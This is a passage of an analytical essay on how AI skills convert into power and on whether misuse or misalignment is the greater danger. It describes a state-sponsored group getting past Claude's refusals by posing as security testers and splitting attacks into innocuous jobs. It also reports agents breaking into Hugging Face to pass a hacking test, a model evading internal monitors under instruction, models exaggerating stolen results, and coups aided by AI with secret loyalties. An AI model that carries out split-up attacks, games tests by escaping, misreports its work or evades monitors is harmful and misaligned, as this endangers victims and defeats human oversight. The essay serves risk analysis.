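| Climate change | More than $117 million in three years to environmental groups | Millions to think tanks run by climate sceptics |

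By late October 2016, Fortune (2016) put the firm's total campaign contributions at more than $42 million, split almost evenly between the two parties. Skill at predicting prices favours neither party. The trading models did not need retraining when Cruz left the race and Mercer's money went to help Trump instead.

Renaissance's donations may also have been split evenly because the firm wanted friends in government whoever won. One tax expert told the Los Angeles Times that its leaders "hedge their political positions, too". The firm lobbied hard to protect tax advantages for hedge funds. A Senate subcommittee had estimated that one of the firm's strategies avoided $6.8 billion in taxes, about 160 times the campaign contributions that Fortune counted. If the donations were meant to protect such advantages, they resembled the spending of the imaginary trading system that lobbied against a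 tax on share dealing.

The climate money is harder to explain this way, since funding both environmental groups and their opponents has no obvious benefit for a trading fund. Simons said that he and Mercer didn't talk politics, and another Republican donor said he had never heard Mercer mention anything that would benefit Renaissance. But when Mercer gave $200,000 to a group trying to unseat Senator John McCain, who had criticized the firm's tax strategy, McCain suggested it was payback.

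Each explanation probably accounts for part of the money. The owners agreed about taxes on their profits but disagreed about much of what the profits should buy. Their disagreement fits the view that outside aims turn trading skill into power. The lobbying fits that view less well, although the people who lobbied also wanted the profits for other things.

### Espionage with a few minutes of supervision

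Medallion's models play no part in political campaigns, so it is easy to separate their work from the owners', but this is harder to do in hacking.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to spy on organizations in several countries. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

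The operators had to get around Claude's training, which discourages it from doing harm. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was helping to test defences. Their software also divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, that looked harmless on their own. A system that would refuse to spy for a foreign government may therefore still do nearly all of the spying if nobody tells it what the jobs are for.

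People stepped in at each of the three steps of conversion.

| Step | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Using the skill | Mapped networks, found flaws, wrote and tested programs to exploit them | Chose the targets and approved the move from searching to attacking |
| Holding the yield | Collected passwords, tested them and set up a hidden account for getting back in | Approved the use of stolen passwords to go deeper, and apparently passed lasting access to other teams |
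| Spending the yield | Sorted stolen data by its value as intelligence | Decided which data to take and keep |

These decisions took little time. In Anthropic's example of a single break-in, Claude works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In its example of a database theft, Claude works for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People therefore contribute about 3 to 5 percent of the working time in these examples. Anthropic's estimate for the whole campaign is higher, at 10 to 20 percent of the effort, perhaps because people also had to build the software and brief Claude.

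The group may not have needed all of these human steps. Somebody had to check the results because Claude often exaggerated them, claiming to have passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. A more reliable model would need less checking. The approvals may have been optional, since the group designed its own software and could presumably have let Claude go from searching to attacking without asking. But even a perfect hacking system would need to be told which secrets the group's sponsor wanted.

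Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, not what happened to the stolen information afterwards, so the evidence is weakest for the last step, turning secrets into power. The reported facts fit the idea that people handled that step, since the group seems to have passed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted.

### Ransoms and stolen computing power

Criminals were dividing the work in much the same way by 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They often didn't understand the networks they were stealing from, and they gave Claude a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password could open, and let it work until it finished.

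An affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. It also copied more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens, which give access to accounts without a password, from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this. The affiliates made money by selling the data and access or by demanding a ransom. To pressure another victim, they posted on a public website material from more than a terabyte of stolen data.

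The attackers also stole computing power. A company that builds a product on an AI model has a secret key that lets its software use the model and bills the company for that use. The attackers used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Because the activity appeared to come from the victim, the attackers were harder to identify. They used the stolen computing power only for hacking, whereas ransom money can be spent on anything.

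In the cases that Anthropic describes, people generally still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common this arrangement is. Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for misuse related to hacking. It found that orchestration, the ability to organize tools and agents into a working operation, distinguished the most dangerous users from low-risk users better than technical skill did. This suggests that the most dangerous users now contribute orchestration.

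If the user adds orchestration, that role could shrink, because AI systems can learn to orchestrate too, and GTG-1002 had already given part of that work to Claude. The user might then supply little more than a goal and a way to collect the money.

### Tools that persuade

A system that is good at persuasion produces influence directly, whereas a thief has to sell stolen data and buy influence with the money. Profits from skilled trading can also pay for skill at persuasion. Mercer put trading profits into Cambridge Analytica, which the Los Angeles Times described as a firm that used consumer data to build psychological profiles of voters.

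In *Persuasion Tools*, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2020) considered what would happen if AI made tools for persuasion much better. A tool that predicts which message will move which voter needs no goal of its own and no general intelligence. A party that uses it well may gain and keep supporters, which gives other parties a reason to copy it. People may also use such tools on themselves, for example by choosing a news service that tells them what their side wants to hear. They could then find it harder to leave their ideology or to debate reasonably with people who hold another.

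The party wants votes and the reader wants agreeable news, but neither has to want a society that argues badly. The tool's users therefore supply the aims that put it to use, but they may not intend its largest effect. Kokotajlo was concerned about even small declines in a society's ability to tell what is true, because they would make the society worse at noticing and solving its other problems.

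In the essay's subtitle, Kokotajlo asks whether there could be an AI takeover "without AGI or agency" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He later called that wording a mistake, although he thought a country ruled by an ideology that had used AI to entrench itself might count as an unusual kind of takeover. In the essay, he expected both the tools and the defences against them to improve, the tools gradually, so the overall decline would be real but not massive. His argument better supports a shift of power between groups of people than a loss of power to machines.

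A small advantage can still decide a close election, though not a lopsided one. Among 10 million voters, a tool that moved one voter in 200 from one candidate to the other would change the margin by 100,000 votes, or one percentage point. The losing candidate could buy the same tool for the next election.

### Which people does a leader need?

People who seize power by force depend on others, as people who seek votes do. They need soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to carry out their decrees and workers to keep the electricity on, any of whom may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this check. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only that leader. A developer could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that passed every safety test and later took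 part in a coup. A few people could also seize control if they alone had access to AI with superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking, weapons development and strategy.

A leader who needs fewer helpers has fewer people who might refuse to take part or expose the plot. As a made-up example, suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has a 5 percent chance of exposing it. The plot then has a 0.6 percent chance of staying secret. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to 60 percent. The difference may be smaller in practice, because real plotters choose helpers they trust and people are more willing to join a plot that seems to be succeeding.

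Obedient AI reduces the number of people who might refuse an illegal order, and it also makes responses to that order more uniform. Some soldiers will usually carry out an illegal order while others refuse, but ten thousand copies of one model will probably all respond in much the same way. If the developer has trained the model firmly against helping with a coup, this uniformity could be a stronger check than soldiers' consciences. Without that training, there is no check at all. Davidson and colleagues want developers to set rules against helping with coups and to examine their systems for secret loyalties.

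The spying campaign of 2025 suggests that a leader might get around the rules by assigning jobs separately, without explaining their purpose. Much of a coup consists of jobs that seem ordinary on their own, such as changing the guards' schedule or drafting an emergency decree, and a system that is given only one of them has little reason to refuse it.

The argument mostly concerns systems more capable than today's, because replacing a whole civil service would require abilities across many fields. Narrow systems could replace only some of the helpers. A system that can only fly armed drones, for example, would replace pilots, but the leader would still need people to arm and repair the drones and to govern the country afterwards. Nobody has carried out such a coup, so there is no evidence yet about how many people it would take.

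### When rivals have the same tools

Davidson and colleagues also recommend that developers share their most capable systems with several independent parties, so that no single group has sole access. This relies on the most common objection to all these worries, that rivals and defenders can use the same tools. Barak and Edelman similarly argued that people could use short-term AI systems to defend themselves against AI with long-term goals. Anthropic argues that the abilities GTG-1002 exploited are also crucial for defence, and its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the campaign. In politics, for example, Simons's and Mercer's donations worked against each other.

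But giving attackers and defenders the same tools doesn't guarantee that they will be evenly matched. Suppose a company has 200 machines, each with a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could use. An attacker who can test them all has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one flaw. If the company's own AI halves the number of flaws, the attacker's chance falls only to 63 percent. To get it below 5 percent, the company would have to remove more than 97 percent of the flaws. This example somewhat exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because an attacker who gets into one machine may still be unable to reach the payroll.

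A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malicious programs. When a program was detected, the agents rewrote and retested it until it was no longer detected. Each new detection used to put a heavy burden on such groups by forcing them to build new tools. Anthropic believes that AI has shifted that burden back to defenders, and that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, adapt faster than defenders can.

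Timing matters even more in the argument about coups. If a company or government has a system six months before anyone else, its rivals may get the same one too late to stop a coup. Those rivals would also need enough computing power to run it on a similar scale. The objection is therefore weaker when one group is far ahead than when many people can already use roughly the same models, as with ordinary hacking and political advertising.

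Even a perfect balance between rivals can leave everyone else worse off. Simons required candidates who wanted his money to explain how they would deal with global warming. Cruz displeased the Mercers when he balked at endorsing Trump, but he later changed his mind. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that he would need their money if he ran again. Simons and the Mercers limited what each other could achieve, but both had influence over politicians that few voters have. Such competition may stop any one user from dominating but still shift power towards the people who own the tools.

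### When the user is another AI system

The user who supplies wide aims to a narrow system can be another AI system, since AI systems already use other AI systems. People often state the condition for danger too narrowly, saying that a narrow system gains general power only if it has wide aims itself or serves a human who does.

In GTG-1002's software, one instance of Claude planned the attack and gave jobs to other instances, so their immediate user was an AI system. A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007 also used a lead agent to divide jobs among many subordinate agents. Some of the group's research and data collection continued while its members were away. In both cases, though, people supplied the purpose. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents gave one another assignments that no person had asked for, but mostly to get better test scores.

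Suppose a planning system has a wide aim of its own, such as controlling as many factories as possible. It can't hack or trade, but it can pay for services. It rents a hacking system to read its competitors' files, a trading system to make money, and a persuasion system to win over the officials who approve its purchases. Each does a narrow job well, and no test would find outside aims in any of them. They don't collude and may have no information about each other. No human has the aim of controlling the factories, so anyone who looked only for a human with outside aims would conclude that all three rented systems were safe.

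We can fix the condition by letting "user" include machines. The revised condition is harder to apply, because a developer who wants to rule out conversion has to know about every customer and whoever that customer is acting for. None of the documented cases involves an AI user with a stable wide aim of its own. But the criminals who used stolen keys show that a provider may not know who is sending a request, and GTG-1002 showed that lying about one's purpose can work for a while. A hacking service could require a passport to open an account, which would keep out a machine acting alone but not one that had paid somebody to sign up for it.

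## Is the danger mainly misalignment or misuse?

A bank that finds an AI system has broken into its payroll server will start by changing its passwords, whether a thief directed the system or it acted on its own. The company that built the system has to find out which happened, because it would respond to misuse by closing the thief's account and to misalignment by retraining the system, and neither fix addresses the other problem. Developers and governments have drawn up several schemes for classifying such risks, and all of them include hacking, sometimes more than once.

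### Sorting by culprit or by harm

Shah and colleagues sort risks by who, if anyone, means harm, rather than by field, because risks with the same kind of culprit tend to need the same safeguards. Besides misuse and misalignment, they describe two kinds of harm without a culprit. In a mistake, the system doesn't know that its actions will cause harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, where changing any one of them wouldn't have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues leave both out of their plans. They expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe mistakes, and they think structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily create.

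The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, sorts risks by the type of harm. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign it must always assess four risks: large-scale manipulation of people, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Cyber offence means enabling large and sophisticated attacks, for instance by making them easier for malicious people. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

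The Code also lists possible sources of risk, divided mainly into what a model can do, what it tends to do and what it has access to. The abilities start with offensive hacking, the tendencies include "power-seeking", and the kinds of access include computing power. So one skill can lead to either harm. A model good at hacking could help a gang attack a hospital, which is cyber offence, or break out of its developer's network and prevent anyone from shutting it down, which is loss of control. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly extended its own safety framework to cover future scenarios in which a misaligned model interferes with its operators' ability to direct, modify or stop it.

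The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence for policymakers, sorts risks into three broad categories. As the think tank IISD summarizes them, cyberattacks come under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and effects on jobs and human autonomy under systemic risks. But the section on loss of control refers back to the one on cyberattacks, because a system could use hacking to stop people from regaining control of it. The report also says that somebody might deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine human control. Such a system fits poorly under "malfunctions", since it would be working as that person intended.

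Tampering is even harder to classify as misuse or misalignment. Someone who secretly trained a hidden objective into a model would be misusing it, but to its developer and other users, the model would be misaligned. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but according to the same review, nobody has established whether such tampering is feasible in practice.

### One rating, two dangers

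OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts by skill. It tracks three areas in which new abilities could lead to severe harm, and cybersecurity is one of them. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given to a model before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The model can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and write programs that exploit them, without human help.
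- The model can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the score might be too high because Astra could have seen the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

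Either a perfectly obedient model or a treacherous one could have produced all these results. OpenAI concluded that it had to guard against both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself. The second danger exists inside the company before any customer has access, and it was one reason OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already given two separate reasons for stronger safeguards. One was the attack on Hugging Face, which was evidence of what agents would do, although Astra took no part in it. The other was early evidence from tests of what Astra could do.

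OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators, applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to legal requirements such as the EU's. It has separate risk levels for cyber offence and loss of control, and the skill that earned Astra a single rating under the Preparedness Framework is relevant to both. These arrangements may not last, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework.

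### Whose aim drives the conversion?

The table sorts cases by whose aim turned a skill into power, since we can't always infer that from the culprit or the harm. Two of its examples are hypothetical because nobody has documented a real case.

| Whose aim drives the conversion | Example | Usual label | Safeguard that addresses it most directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's outside aim | GTG-1002 uses Claude to spy on companies and governments | Misuse | Limits on who has access, and for what |
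| The system's outside aim | A trading system secretly wants more lighthouses (hypothetical) | Misalignment | Training the system's goals |
| The system's in-domain goal | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face to pass a hacking test | Misalignment or reward hacking | Confinement and limits on scope |
| Nobody's | Automated companies use up farmland and drinking water that people need (hypothetical) | Structural risk | Rules for institutions |

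Two of these cases count as misalignment, but they would need different fixes. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming system that is rewarded each time one of its code changes goes into use. It learns to pursue getting its changes into use rather than writing good code. When its developers trust it enough to relax their oversight, it slips in a flaw that lets it put later changes into use without anyone's approval. Shah and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. The term also describes the trading system with its lighthouses, but the programming system has no goals outside programming.

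Training that system to want good code would remove its reason to submit bad code, but it might still have a reason to seize computers if it wanted to produce as much good code as possible. The developer therefore also has to limit what the system can access and how long it works. These limits also help if the system has a goal outside coding, such as building lighthouses, but it would then have a reason to look for a way around them in every job, including the easy ones.

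Developers combine these safeguards differently at different stages. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's goals. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and tests its barriers by having its strongest models try to break out. A model needs wider access once people use it for practical work, so OpenAI then relies more on the model's training and on controls built into the product.

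A single incident can also combine several aims. Suppose a thief tells a hacking system to rob one bank, and the system takes over a hospital's computers to work faster. The thief wanted the money but may never have thought of the hospital. Banning the thief from using the system would have prevented both harms, whereas confining the system would have protected only the hospital. Harm that neither a person nor a system aimed at does not always call for new institutions. If a badly written hacking program spreads further than its author planned, the author should have tested it better.

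### What perfect obedience would leave

If every AI system did exactly what its user meant, the danger from misalignment would disappear, but the danger from misuse would not shrink. No system would pursue an outside aim of its own against its user's wishes. Nor would an in-domain goal lead a system to take over strangers' computers, because someone who asks for a test of one company's server doesn't mean that. But a thief could still use an obedient system to rob banks. Most of the harms that no person or system aims at would also remain, since an economy of obedient systems could still crowd people out.

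This depends on the system doing what its user means. A system that followed only the literal words could still lobby for lower taxes after someone told it to maximize the year's profit. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models*, faithfulness to human intent is the foundation of the new version, and models should understand what people intend instead of following instructions literally. The new version also lists minimizing harm as a separate value, which makes sense because some users intend harm.

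It also matters whom the system obeys. If it puts its developer's wishes above its user's, it can refuse the thief but will help a developer who wants to take part in a coup. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, such help would be neither misuse nor misalignment, because both require harm that the developer didn't intend. They acknowledge that their categories don't cover everything, but this gap is large because developers have the earliest access to the strongest systems.

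Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that is better at working out what its user wants is also more useful to a criminal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider both misalignment and misuse potentially catastrophic in future AI systems with general intelligence. They think developers could in principle align systems without increasing the risk of misuse, but that good governance is essential either way.

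### Thieves already exist

Misuse is a worry whatever AI systems themselves want, because plenty of people already want money, secrets or political office, and some will break the law to get them. The spies and extortionists who used Claude already had their aims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds strong evidence that criminal and state-sponsored groups use AI in their attacks, and notes that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to people with less skill. By contrast, nobody has yet documented an AI system that had a stable goal of its own outside its field and turned a narrow skill into power.

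Technical defences against misuse also have to work against people who keep trying. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get past a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further filters and can watch for accounts that keep trying. Still, the risk from repeated attempts helps explain why OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, which kept most people from making such attempts at all.

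Access limits keep out some honest defenders who want to fix flaws. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

There is better evidence of how often people try to misuse AI than of how much it helps them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI has mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger, and that its effect on the total number and severity of attacks is uncertain. Criminals who use AI in ransom attacks still have to collect the ransom and avoid arrest.

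### One flaw in every copy

The best argument for worrying mainly about misalignment is that two things that restrain human criminals may not restrain an AI system. An AI system doesn't fear prison, which deters many people. Large crimes also usually require accomplices who might talk, but an AI system's accomplices could be copies of itself, and if its goals have a flaw, every copy has the same flaw.

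Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of stealing from it this year. About 100 will steal, and the company can plan for that. Now suppose it replaces them with 10,000 copies of one model, which has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that makes every copy steal. The average is still 100 thieves. But a plot that needs 5,000 thieves is practically impossible with the employees, and has a 1 percent chance with the copies. If the worry is losing a whole company or a country, that 1 percent matters more than the average.

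Real copies behave less uniformly than this. A few agents held back during the attack on Hugging Face, so a shared flaw may make every copy more likely to misbehave without making all of them do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 before that attack, found only limited evidence on whether interacting agents collude or fail together.

Copying also makes misuse worse. A jailbreak that works on one copy will probably work on the others, so a criminal who finds a good one can sell it to thousands of people. This narrows the difference in scale between misuse by a few criminals and misalignment across countless identical machines. Misalignment is still the more likely cause of thousands of systems acting together against everyone's wishes, because each person who buys a jailbreak has to want to use it and has something to lose.

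Developers can also correct every copy at once. OpenAI built tests from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its problem. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but the tests closely resembled an incident that OpenAI already knew about, and Astra did worse than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's September simulation. OpenAI may have corrected only one form of the flaw and left another in every copy.

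The worst outcomes from misalignment also require several conditions at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three: a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this combination is, and some consider it implausible. Shah and colleagues expect that capable models will learn to plan and that training will often reward the wrong thing. They are least sure whether a model would acquire an unwanted long-term goal, which they rate as anything from very unlikely to plausible. As of 2025, they had seen models learn unintended goals, but no long-term ones.

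### Higher stakes for both

Some people don't single out either misalignment or misuse as the main danger. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes protections against harmful hacking "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". On this view, a skill that can be turned into power makes either failure more harmful, but isn't evidence that either will happen. If a hacking system becomes able to steal twice as much, both a thief using it and a misaligned system acting on its own could take twice as much, so the ratio between the two dangers stays the same.

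That is right about the stakes, and some safeguards work against both dangers. A monitor can stop a break-in whether the system or its user intended it. But checking customers' identities won't stop a misaligned system, and a thief whose request looks legitimate can still use a system trained to respect its scope. Safeguards also take resources that a developer could use elsewhere. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead. A developer deciding where the next million dollars will do the most good needs a separate estimate of each danger.

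Convertibility raises the likelihood of both misuse and misalignment as well as their stakes, so the claim that it predicts neither is also too strong. A tool that produces money or passwords attracts people who want them, unlike a chess engine. A larger yield can also make it worthwhile for a system that cares only about its task to acquire such resources first. But we can't infer from convertibility how much more likely each failure becomes.

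### What incident counts leave out

Counting incidents can't settle whether misuse or misalignment is the main danger, because people discover the two in different ways. Victims may notice a theft, and a developer may notice suspicious requests, but only if the thief uses the developer's own service. A criminal who runs an openly available model at home leaves no record with anyone. Misaligned behaviour is mostly discovered when a developer or tester reads what agents did, often in tests that never affected the public.

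Suppose there are 100 cases of misuse in a year and people discover 10 percent of them, while there are 20 cases of misalignment and people discover 90 percent. The published figures would show 10 cases of misuse and 18 of misalignment, although misuse was five times as common. With different discovery rates, the figures could overstate the share of misuse just as badly.

These rates are also changing. OpenAI now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, as well as its employees' use of its programming agent, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When the company replayed the Hugging Face attack, the new monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the original breach. Such monitors will find incidents that previously would have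 been missed, so the number of known cases could rise even if models behave better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that an observed increase in cyberattacks could reflect better detection.

Someone then has to decide what to publish. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports on behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI chose which cases to disclose, and the six may be a small fraction of the total. The EU's rules leave companies less choice about serious incidents. The law firm BCLP notes that they have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These rules may not cover an agent that tries to cheat and fails, because it need not cause either kind of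 incident.

### How the balance shifts

Leaving the counts aside, harm from a user's outside aim still looks like the more likely danger at present, because it needs only a capable tool and a person with a motive, and both exist. A system's in-domain goal can also cause harm, as it did in the July attack. It is hard to say how common this is in ordinary use, because the clearest cases come from hacking tests in which developers had removed some safeguards. The evidence is weakest for harm from a system's own outside aim, although such harm might be the hardest to reverse.

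Misalignment will probably become a larger part of the danger as systems do more of the work of turning skill into power. When a person chooses each target and decides what to do with the results, the system has little opportunity to act in ways nobody intended, but it can still be very useful to a thief. A system that works alone for days, keeps its own passwords and pays for its own servers has many more opportunities to act in unintended ways.

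Suppose that one task in 100,000 comes from a malicious user who gets past the safeguards, however long the task is. Suppose also that a system working for an honest user has a one-in-a-million chance of going astray per hour of work.

| Length of each task | Cases of misuse per million tasks | Cases of misalignment per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 1 |
| 10 hours | 10 | 10 |
| 100 hours | 10 | 100 |

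The rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If the risk of going astray accumulates with time and the share of malicious users doesn't, misalignment eventually becomes the more common failure. Better training would make this happen later, and longer tasks with broader access would make it happen sooner. Misuse doesn't become less common, and it probably becomes more serious, since a malicious user gets more out of a 100-hour task than a one-hour one. More people could also attempt it, because a system that can do the whole job requires less from its user.

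Longer tasks also make people more dependent on automated monitors. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to perform certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. Because Astra was following instructions, this isn't evidence that it would choose to do so on its own. But someone who stole the model could give it the same instructions, and a misaligned system could act this way without being told to.
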